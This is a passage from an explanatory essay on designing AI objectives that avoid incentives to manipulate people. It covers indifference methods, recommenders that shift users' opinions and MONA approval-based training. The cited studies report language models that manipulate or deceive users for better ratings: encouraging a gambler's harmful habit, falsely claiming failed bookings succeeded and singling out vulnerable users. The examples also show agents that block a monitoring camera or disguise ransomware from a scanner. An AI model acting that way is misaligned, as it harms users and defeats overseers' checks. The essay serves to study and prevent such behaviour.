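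The system has no reason to avoid that opponent either. Armstrong and Gorman note that methods like this often still allow the bad policy and remove only part of the incentive for it. If the system broke ties at random, half of all new players would still lose to the flaming sword and overpay.

### The mace

Another version of the example replaces the flaming sword with a Flaming Poisoning Raging Mace of Doom. The mace also costs 20 and is no better than the longsword, but players have to use it differently. Someone who loses to a skilled opponent with a mace starts to learn how to fight with one, so the match changes both ranking and skill.

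| Opponent's weapon | Ranking after the match | Skill learned | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Unchanged | Sword | 5 |
| Mace | Mace overrated | Mace | 20 |

To score the opponent with the mace, the system has to predict what a player with mace skill and an unchanged ranking would spend. Its data include no such player, and two models fit all of the data. In the ranking model, players pay 20 because they overrate the mace, while in the skill model they do so because they have learned to use it.

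| Case | Ranking model | Skill model |
|---|---|---|
| Longsword match | 5 | 5 |
| Mace match as it really happens | 20 | 20 |
| Mace match with the original ranking | 5 | 20 |

If the system learns the ranking model, the protection works and both opponents score 5. If it learns the skill model, the mace match scores 20, and the system has as much incentive to manipulate the player as it did before the designers intervened. Giving each model some probability reduces this incentive but doesn't remove it. If the skill model has probability $q$, the mace match scores $20q + 5(1-q) = 5 + 15q$, which is more than 5 whenever $q$ is above zero.

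The skill model might be false. Perhaps players buy the mace only because they overrate it, and skill predicts spending only because it changes at the same time as this belief. Better data would then solve the problem. For example, the game could tell some players after a mace match that the two weapons are equally good, and record what they buy. But if the skill model is true, better data would confirm that the mace match is profitable. The designers' mistake would then be protecting the ranking but not skill.

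Armstrong and Gorman describe the general problem in terms of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If the system chooses each opponent half the time, ranking and skill share one bit of information in the mace game, because either one reveals the other. In the sword game they share none, because skill never varies. When a protected variable shares information with an unprotected one, a model may base its predictions on the unprotected one, so replacing the protected one will have little effect.

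Armstrong and Gorman expect this to be the usual outcome. A system with no data on rankings would find that mace skill correlates with high spending, because both result from the mace match. Giving the system ranking data and then fixing the ranking may weaken this correlation, but there is no general reason for it to disappear. They argue this but don't test it. The severity of the problem in practice will depend on how often the data include players whose ranking and skill changed separately.

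### Unusual players

A real game would have a few players who learn to use the mace without changing their ranking, but these players may be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who buys the mace because it looks good and doesn't notice how powerful the weapons are. If most players with mace skill and an unchanged ranking are like this artist, the system will predict that they spend 20, and it will choose everyone's opponents based on how such artists behave.

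This happens because the formula conditions on an unchanged ranking, which selects unusual players. An intervention would instead take an ordinary player and restore their ranking from outside. The lottery objection to Armstrong's method for off switches depends on the same difference between conditioning and intervening. In a follow-up post, *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow* (2021), Armstrong confirms that the game example uses the conditioning, or "evidential", kind of counterfactual, but finds that interventions also give strange results.

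In the post's example, a journalist at a murder trial blurts out that the accused took part in a gang brawl, and the judge tells the jury to disregard it. Suppose a juror obeys by setting "took part in the brawl" to false through an intervention. The juror still remembers what the journalist and the judge said, and must explain why they said it. A conspiracy to frame the accused would explain it, so the juror concludes that the accused is innocent, which is not what the judge intended.

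Armstrong considers two other readings of the judge's instruction. The juror could imagine the most similar world in which nobody mentioned the brawl. Or a juror who knows too much because they are a friend of the accused could reason as a stranger would. These readings require a measure of similarity between worlds, or a decision about what the counterfactual is for, so picking out a variable and specifying its value is not enough.

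Armstrong and Gorman suggest avoiding the problem by basing the counterfactual on a random future event, as Armstrong's original scheme for utility indifference does. Such an event shares no information with anything the agent can affect now, so nobody has to list what else stays the same. This could work for an off switch, but a player's ranking isn't a random future event.

### Side effects and manipulation

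Tom Everitt, one of Carey's co-authors, agreed in a reply to the post that an agent with no control incentive on a variable may still influence it as a side effect, especially when the variable and the agent's utility are statistically dependent. He said the concept of a control incentive captures whether controlling the variable can be a subgoal. This is why *Agent Incentives* added the word "instrumental" to the name.

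Armstrong answered that the problem is "more dangerous than that", because an agent can learn to behave as if it were specifically manipulating the protected variable. Suppose the shop sells ten expensive weapons, each with its own technique, and players buy whichever weapon they overrate most. A system with the skill model will look for the technique that goes with the highest spending, so it will end up choosing the match that distorts players' rankings the most. This differs from the case of the robot that broke a vase, because that robot wasn't looking for the route with the most vases.

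Ward and colleagues' test for intention doesn't detect this. The system would still choose the mace match if the player were going to overrate the mace anyway, so by their definition it doesn't intend to change the ranking.

Everitt's reply shows that the theorem about instrumental control incentives is still correct, and Armstrong and Gorman don't dispute it. They object that the theorem applies to the objective in the diagram, while the system maximises an estimate it learned from data. That estimate can reward manipulation even when the objective doesn't. Carey and colleagues had already warned that the absence of an incentive means little in practice if some variables act as proxies for others.

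Farquhar and colleagues later connected the objection to stability, their condition that actions not aimed at a variable are unlikely to harm it. They accept that an agent with no incentive to influence a delicate variable might still do so systematically if the variable shares information with the agent's utility. They leave these "incentivized side-effects" to future work. Their account makes clear what designers assume when they use a path-specific objective, but doesn't give them a way to check that assumption.

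### Cats and pandas

In the comments on Armstrong and Gorman's post, Holtman gives an example where ignoring changes of opinion does alter what a system chooses. A recommender picks five posts to suggest one after another, and the user either clicks the next link or leaves. The user clicks a cat link 50% of the time and the first panda link 40% of the time. But reading a panda post makes the user so interested in pandas that they click every later panda link.

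With five cat posts, the expected number of clicks is $0.5 + 0.5^2 + \dots + 0.5^5 \approx 0.97$. With five panda posts, 40% of users click all five links and the others click none, so the expected number is $0.4 \times 5 = 2$. If opinions stayed as they were, each panda link would get a click 40% of the time, and the expected number would be $0.4 + 0.4^2 + \dots + 0.4^5 \approx 0.66$.

| Posts | Expected clicks | Expected clicks with original opinions |
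|---|---|---|
| Five cat posts | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Five panda posts | 2.00 | 0.66 |

An ordinary recommender shows pandas, while one that scores posts using users' original opinions shows cats and gets about half as many clicks. Holtman describes this as a kind of short-sightedness, because the second recommender does less to change opinions than getting the most clicks would require. But if every available post changes what users think, their opinions will change whichever posts the recommender shows.

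The example works because Holtman assumes that the recommender's model is correct. Its data include users who see a panda link before their opinion has changed, so it can learn the 40% figure. But the data don't include users who see a second panda link after reading the first post without becoming more interested in pandas. If the first post also taught readers the pandas' names, a model could attribute the later clicks to this knowledge. Five panda posts would then score 2 again, as in the mace game under the skill model. Holtman therefore shows that the method can remove a profitable manipulation, and Armstrong and Gorman show that it may fail to do so if the system has to learn the model from data. Armstrong replied to Holtman that they mainly agreed.

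Designers could try to fill such gaps by training the system on made-up cases. *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility* illustrates a difficulty with this, using an AI that orders food for a meetup. In training, people ask for a randomly chosen dish regardless of what the AI does, and the AI earns reward for providing that dish. What they say is evidence of the right dish, so the AI pays attention to it and has no reason to manipulate them. In real use, people object to a dish just after the AI suggests it. If this happens often enough, the AI may conclude that they are reacting to its suggestions and that their words are no longer evidence of which dish earns reward. It would then have no reason to listen to them. The post concludes that made-up cases need the same statistical properties as real ones, but offers no method for achieving this on a large scale.

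### Three ways to choose the wrong variable

Designers may protect a measurement instead of the thing it measures. Suppose they ask players to rate the weapons after each match and protect the rating. Like the questionnaire score in the recommender example, the rating reflects the real variable but doesn't affect the utility. A system with a correct causal model can replace the new rating with the old one and still predict that players who lose to the flaming sword will pay 20, so the protection fails even in the sword game, where protecting the ranking itself was enough.

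Real recommenders have a similar problem, because developers mostly infer opinions from clicks. Holtman doubts that they can work out a user's original opinions from that user's clicks alone. They can combine data from many users, for example by sorting users into interest groups, but it is then hard to separate the opinions people started with from those they formed after seeing the recommendations. Carey and colleagues suggest a model that treats posts as independent, or one that learns from showing each user a single post. Holtman objects that posts aren't independent in practice. The single-post method would work, but it would leave so little data that recommendations might become much worse.

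Another mistake is to protect only one of several linked variables, as in the mace game. Designers could also protect skill, and Holtman draws a version of the graph that does this. The system then scores a mace match as though the player had learned nothing from it. But there may be other ways to raise spending. For instance, an opponent could win and steal all of the player's possessions, so the player has to buy replacements. Each additional protected variable makes the system less able to raise spending by any means. Holtman points out that if designers keep adding protected variables, it would be simpler to choose opponents at random.

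Designers may also draw the graph at the wrong level. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) re-examines the recommender that maximises predicted clicks. In the recommender's graph, no path to the utility runs through the user's changed opinions, so the usual test finds no incentive to influence them. But developers commonly train the click predictor on data from past users, whose clicks reflect how posts changed their opinions. If people responded to posts differently, the predictor would be different, and the recommender would learn to choose different posts.

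The original graph leaves this out because it contains only the variables and not their mechanisms, the rules that determine their values. Kenton and colleagues add a node for each mechanism, which reveals a path from the way people's opinions change, through the click predictor, to the recommender's policy. They conclude that the graphical test is reliable only if nothing in the graph influences the mechanisms of non-decision variables.

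Their approach also suggests an experiment. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. In the mace game, the designers could show every player proof that the weapons are equally good, so that matches no longer change the ranking, and then retrain the system. If players had been buying the mace only because they overrated it, spending after a mace match would fall to 5 and the system would lose its preference for mace opponents. The designers would learn that the system had been exploiting the ranking, although their graph showed no incentive to do so.

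A graph can also be too detailed, as Kenton and colleagues show with the earlier example of the actor and the critic. If the graph treats only the critic as an agent, the test finds no incentive to influence the environment, although the system as a whole is clearly trying to influence it. A coarser graph, with fewer variables and a single agent, shows the incentive.

### Finding variables in learned models

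These experiments require that somebody can measure and change each variable, but a neural network trained on players' behaviour has no part labelled "ranking". Research on causal representation learning tries to recover causal variables from raw data. According to *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026), changing one learned variable should correspond to changing one real variable, with the effects that the causal structure implies. Predicting well isn't enough to meet this requirement. Causal variables may also depend on each other, so a method that looks for statistically independent variables may not find them. In the mace game, such a method would probably merge ranking and skill into one variable.

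*Concept Modulation Models* (2026) reviews what researchers need to recover such variables. A 2023 result covers models in which the hidden variables affect each other and the data linearly. A perfect intervention on each hidden variable, which cuts it off from its usual causes, is enough to identify them all, and in the worst case it is also necessary. For the game, this would mean changing players' rankings without affecting their skill, and vice versa. Other results allow weaker interventions, or interventions whose targets the researchers don't know.

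Designers could instead look for the protected variable inside a network they have already trained. A common tool is a probe, a simple model trained to predict a variable from the network's internal activity. But as *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) explains, a successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information. In the mace game, a probe for ranking could be perfectly accurate on a network that represents only skill, because each can be inferred from the other.

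A better test is to edit the internal representation and see what changes. In the same paper, an edit must leave unrelated information intact and make later predictions follow the intended course. The paper compares each edit with several controls, including no edit, a random edit, and an edit to the wrong target. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) studies similar edits in four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. It divides the effect of a concept's internal representation on the output into the three factors in its title, and finds that capacity predicts how much an intervention changes.

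To restore a player's original ranking inside such a network, the designers would have to check that the edit changes the ranking the network uses to predict spending without changing the player's skill. They would have to check this on players who know how to use a mace but don't overrate it, and the original data contain no such players.

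## Language models and the people who rate them

Developers can train a chatbot on users' ratings of its replies. The reward then depends on the user's judgement, so a reply that wins the user over gets a higher reward, whether or not it is good. This makes the user's judgement the protected variable. Designers want the model to learn from it without trying to manipulate it.

Path-specific objectives are a poor fit for language models trained on people's ratings. A recommender can get some clicks without changing what the user thinks, so its objective can count those clicks and leave out the rest. A chatbot's reply earns reward only through its effect on what the user thinks of the reply. If the designers left out that effect, they would have nothing to train on. The signaller in Sahbane and colleagues' betting game learned nothing for the same reason.

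### What models learn from users' ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on ratings from simulated users. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developer had already trained to avoid harmful replies. Language models also played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers treated the top-rated sixteenth of the conversations as if users had given them a thumbs-up, and the bottom-rated sixteenth as if users had given them a thumbs-down. They trained the model to reply more like the first group and less like the second, then repeated the process with new conversations.

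They chose four settings in which a user's rating might be a poor guide to the quality of a reply.

| Setting | Replies per conversation | Why the rating misleads | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | 1 | The user wants support for a harmful habit | To encourage the habit |
| Booking | 2 | The user can't see that the booking tool failed | To claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
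| Advice | 2 | A harmful choice feels good at first | To leave out the drawbacks, so that the user makes that choice |
| Politics | 1 | The user likes agreement | To agree with even the most extreme views |

The model learned these behaviours within a few rounds. In one conversation, it encouraged a pharmacist with a gambling habit to sell medicine from her pharmacy and told her how to hide it. Gemma-2 models from Google, with up to 27 billion parameters, changed in the same direction.

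Every user in these runs rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would prefer honest advice. Williams and colleagues therefore mixed vulnerable users with others who rated good advice highly. The model saw a short description of each user before replying. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, it learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

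Some invented ratings show why training would favour this.

| Reply | Rating from a vulnerable user | Rating from another user |
|---|---|---|
| Encourages the habit | 9 | 1 |
| Discourages the habit | 3 | 8 |

If 2% of users are vulnerable, a model that always discourages the habit gets an average rating of 7.90, while one that encourages it only in vulnerable users gets 8.02. The rating triples in the few conversations where the two models behave differently, so a model can learn this behaviour in training, but a developer who watches the average will hardly notice the difference.

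The descriptions of vulnerable users called them gullible or dependent on the chatbot, which might have made them too easy to identify. In follow-up experiments, half of the users were vulnerable and the researchers varied the clues. When the only clue was a favourite colour, red for vulnerable users and blue for the others, the model learned to target vulnerable users even faster. When it had no clue at the start and had to find out who was vulnerable by talking to them, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

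The obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing in standard safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. It did improve the model's scores on public tests, which could falsely reassure a developer. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, and in the booking setting it stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. But the model then learned to divert users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. Tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language did not detect the problem. With 2% of users vulnerable, the trained model scored about the same as the original.

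Simulated users can't show how often this would happen with real people, and some of the settings are artificial (the booking tool, for instance, always fails). Williams and colleagues argue that these limitations matter less than they seem to, because a small minority of real users with exploitable ratings would be enough for it to happen. They also cite work from the same period by Wen and colleagues, who found that training on human feedback can lead models to mislead their raters on factual and coding questions.

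Williams and colleagues call the behaviour "feedback gaming" and distinguish it from feedback tampering, in which a model changes a person's values or preferences in a deeper and more lasting way. The distinction matters for variable indifference because the user's preferences stay the same in both the therapy and booking settings. In the therapy setting, the model exploits the existing judgement of a vulnerable user who already wants encouragement, so an objective that scored the reply using the user's original preferences would still give it a 9. In the booking setting, the model gets its rating by giving the user a false belief.

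The researchers also had a trained model reason in writing before replying. Its reasoning nearly always justified the harmful reply, usually by appealing to the user's well-being and sometimes by misreading the user's situation. Training had not included any written reasoning.

One safeguard, which OpenAI described in September 2026, is to hide a model's reasoning from the automated graders that score it during training. A grader that can't see the reasoning can't reward the model for making it look good, which removes the most direct pressure to distort it. But the grader still scores the answer that the reasoning leads to, so training strengthens whatever reasoning tends to come before a high score. The experiment above suggests that a model's reasoning can become distorted even when training acts only on its replies.

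### What counts as leaving preferences alone

Over a longer period, a chatbot may also change what its users want. It seems natural to ask that the system leave people's preferences alone, but this could mean several things. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) compare eight objectives for an AI that serves someone whose preferences change. They find that each objective either allows undesirable influence or makes the AI too cautious to be useful.

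They write $\theta_t$ for a person's state of mind at step $t$, including beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, and $R_\theta$ for the reward function of someone in state $\theta$. If people rate each action as it happens, the system maximises

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}),$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the world, $a_t$ is the system's action and $H$ is the number of steps it plans for.

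In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob rates this at −100 before he changes and at 100 afterwards. Over three steps the system gets −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so with three or more steps its best plan is to convert him. If Bob instead gives one rating at the end for everything that happened, a single step is enough, because the converted Bob approves of his conversion. Carroll and colleagues think that the usual way of training language models on human ratings resembles this second case, since people compare replies after reading them.

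One answer is to score everything with the reward function Bob had at the start. The system then leaves him alone. But if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when it arrived, it will keep him one, and if he lost interest, it would try to draw him back in. A system with this objective can also change the preferences the objective is based on. In another example, Derek dreams of being a poet but would dislike the life. The policy that scores best by his present ambition is to push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he comes to hate it and his own rating falls to −10 at every step.

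Farquhar and colleagues scored recommenders by the preferences a person would have had without the system, but this doesn't help Derek. Without the system, he would have kept dreaming of poetry, so it still pushes him into poetry. His change of heart is only a side effect, and the system gains nothing from it.

Carroll and colleagues define influence so that it includes such cases. They compare a policy $\pi$ with an inaction policy $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ and say that $\pi$ influences the person's reward function if

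$$P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid \pi) \neq P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid \pi_{\text{noop}}).$$

An objective creates an incentive to influence a variable if every optimal policy influences it. This incentive is close to Carey's impact incentive and broader than an instrumental control incentive. A system can therefore be indifferent to a person's preferences and still have an incentive, in this sense, to influence them.

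Designers could forbid influence altogether by allowing only policies for which the two distributions are the same. In most of the paper's examples, the only acceptable policy is then to do nothing. A looser rule allows influence if the result scores at least as high as inaction under every reward function the person could come to have. This would permit some teaching and therapy, but Bob's two reward functions conflict so strongly that the system again has to do nothing.

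We can't tell which rule is right from the numbers alone. Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence may seem desirable in a different story with the same numbers. Suppose Bob is a pupil who hates his first lesson and later values what he learned. The ratings could still be −100 and 100, but most people would now want the system to go ahead. Someone who asks for indifference to preferences therefore has to specify which preferences count when the system scores its actions, and whether side effects like Derek's are acceptable.

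### Approval before the consequences

MONA avoids some of these choices by rewarding each step with an overseer's approval, given before the consequences are known, instead of with later rewards.

Farquhar and colleagues give an example of a scheme that MONA would prevent. An agent that earns money by using a computer discovers that it can send ransomware, but a scanner catches the malicious code. If developers train the agent on the scanner's verdicts with ordinary reinforcement learning, it may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. A MONA agent would have no reason to learn this, because compressing the file wouldn't look more useful to the overseer, even if the overseer had never thought of the trick.

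They tested longer schemes in a small grid called Camera Dropbox, where an agent pushes boxes into a hole. The agent gains 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 for each step. The run ends when a camera detects a box going into the hole, so the agent is supposed to deliver one box. But it can block the camera's view with a box and then push in both. The point for a second box offsets the penalty for up to 100 extra steps, and a run lasts at most 50, so the agent scores higher by blocking the camera. For a MONA agent, blocking the camera brings only a penalty, unless the overseer approves of it.

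*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the rates for trained neural networks, using data that the MONA researchers released. The last row comes from Heath's own experiments.

| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Delivers one box as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

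The exact approval in the second row came from calculating how well a policy with the intended behaviour would do from each position. Real overseers are less reliable, so in another version Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval and varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised. With accurate approval, one step was enough. With noisier approval, the agent needed to look further ahead to finish the task, but if it looked too far, it began to block the camera. Even with large errors, some intermediate number of steps gave good performance without blocking the camera, though designers would have to find that number.

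Heath replaced the exact approval with two simple classifiers trained on examples. One estimated the probability that a move belonged to the intended behaviour, the other the probability that it belonged to the camera trick, and the approval was the difference between them. None of the agents learned to trick the camera, but even the best one usually failed at the task. Heath acknowledges that an agent that can barely push a box has little opportunity to cheat. The runs were short, between 768 and 3,072 training steps compared with about a million in the original, and Heath mostly ran each configuration once. The results show that a poor overseer can make a MONA agent useless, but not whether a learned overseer would stop a more capable agent from cheating.

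The cost in performance depends on the overseer's foresight. Suppose that an expert follows a policy $\pi$, and that the approval for an action is the reward the expert would expect to collect from the next state onwards, $V_\pi(s')$. The agent then chooses the action that maximises

$$r^I(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[V_\pi(s')],$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward. Farquhar and colleagues prove that this agent does at least as well as the expert, because at each step it picks the best action for someone who will continue as the expert would. If the expert's policy is already optimal, so is the agent's. An ordinary agent can go on improving beyond this point, so it will usually earn more of the measured reward.

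Designers might try to improve the approval by letting the overseer see more, but this can bring back the problem. Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of options, from an overseer who imagines finishing the task personally to one who plays out the whole task and reports the final reward, which is ordinary reinforcement learning again. Even consulting better forecasters can bring back the problem. In the task where a model hides a loan applicant's nationality in the tone of a summary, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden signal and correctly forecast a high score. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would succeed.

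MONA makes the agent indifferent to a period of time rather than to a named variable. That period includes a user's opinions tomorrow, tomorrow's ratings and the camera's future view of the hole. The agent still has an incentive to influence the judgement of the person who approves the current step, because that judgement falls outside the period.

In the advice setting used by Williams and colleagues, the first reply gets credit for the good mood of a user who has since made a harmful choice. If somebody judged that reply before the user acted on it, the model would gain nothing from the user's later mood. In their therapy and politics settings, the model gives only one reply, and the user likes it immediately. A false claim that a booking has succeeded is also rewarded immediately. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't solve sycophancy of this kind, and they expect developers to combine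 it with better ways of judging single steps. They also recommend making each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate, because an agent can do a lot of damage within a long step.

Looking only one step ahead can even encourage some kinds of influence. In another example by Carroll and colleagues, clickbait gets more clicks today but makes users lose trust in the recommendations. A recommender that considers only the next click always shows clickbait, while one that plans further ahead avoids it. Under MONA, the overseer would have to foresee the loss of trust and disapprove of the clickbait.

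### Not responding to a variable

Another way to deal with flattery and pressure is to train the model so that certain facts about users don't affect its answers. Researchers call this invariance, which is easy to confuse with indifference. An invariant model doesn't react to a variable, while an indifferent one has no incentive to influence it, and a model can have either property without the other. For example, an indifferent recommender still uses your tastes to choose a post, and a chatbot whose answers don't depend on your opinions may still try to change them.

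*Resist and Update* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) studies invariance to pressure. A model works out which of two possibilities is true from evidence of known strength, so there is a correct answer and a correct level of confidence. The researchers then change one thing and see whether the model changes its answer. A user's disagreement counts as evidence if the prompt describes the user as reliable, but not if it describes the user's answers as random. The table gives the share of cases in which each of two sizes of Qwen2.5 changed its answer.

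| What changed | Is it evidence? | 7 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the wording | No | 0% | 0% |
| The user applied pressure | No | 77% | 91% |
| The evidence now favoured the other answer | Yes | 98% | 92% |
| An expert disagreed | Yes | 60% | 92% |
| A user with random answers disagreed | No | 54% | 92% |

Both models responded well to evidence, but they hardly distinguished between an expert and someone whose answers were random. A model trained only to resist pressure also resisted new forms of pressure, but it updated correctly on real evidence only 1% of the time. A model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score on a test that measured only how often it gave in, so Yang and Yeung score resisting pressure and updating on evidence separately.

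Their own method runs the model twice. The first run uses a copy of the prompt with the pressure removed and all the evidence kept. The second uses the real prompt, but the researchers replace part of the model's internal activity, in the layers that determine its answer, with the corresponding activity from the first run. In 300 test cases, the model resisted pressure and updated on evidence every time. Yang and Yeung call this result an upper bound because the method requires someone to have already separated the pressure from the evidence, and in ordinary conversation the same sentence may contain both. A version that needs only one run resisted pressure 73% of the time and updated on evidence 97% of the time.

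Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, consider facts about the user such as race and gender. They write pairs of prompts $x$ and $x'$ that differ only in such a fact, and ask that for every relevant feature $h$ of an answer, such as its advice, assumptions or tone,

$$P(H(Y)=h\mid x) \approx P(H(Y)=h\mid x').$$

Here $Y$ is the answer and $H$ picks out its relevant features. The requirement applies only when the fact is irrelevant to the question. A patient's sex may matter to a medical answer, so the researchers labelled about 2,500 pairs according to whether the difference should affect the response.

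Ordinary training doesn't enforce this because it compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt, not with answers given to other groups. If the reward model scores a warm tone higher for women and a plain list higher for men, the language model learns to answer each group differently. Demir and colleagues report that standard reinforcement learning improved answers overall but widened the gap in quality between groups.

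Comparing the rewards directly would be unreliable, since a reward model may score everything a little higher under one prompt. They therefore take the answers to the man's prompt, change the gendered words, and score them under the woman's prompt alongside the answers she would actually get. Then they do the reverse. With $\tau$ for the change of words and $r$ for the reward model's score, one of their training objectives minimises

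$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}[r(x,\tau(y'))]\bigr)^2+\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[r(x',y')]-\mathbb{E}[r(x',\tau(y))]\bigr)^2,$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are answers to $x$ and $x'$. According to the paper, their methods reduced the differences without lowering quality, and the models still adapted their answers when the information was relevant. The objective requires only equal average scores, so two groups could still get different answers that the reward model happens to like equally.

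Either kind of invariance could stop a model from picking out vulnerable users, but neither would make it indifferent to the user's judgement. With the invented ratings for the therapy setting, if 2% of users are vulnerable, encouraging the harmful habit gets an average rating of 1.16 and discouraging it gets 7.90, so a model that must treat everyone alike gives everybody good advice. If 60% are vulnerable, encouragement gets 5.8 and discouragement gets 5.0, so the model would encourage everyone, including the people who would have preferred honest advice.
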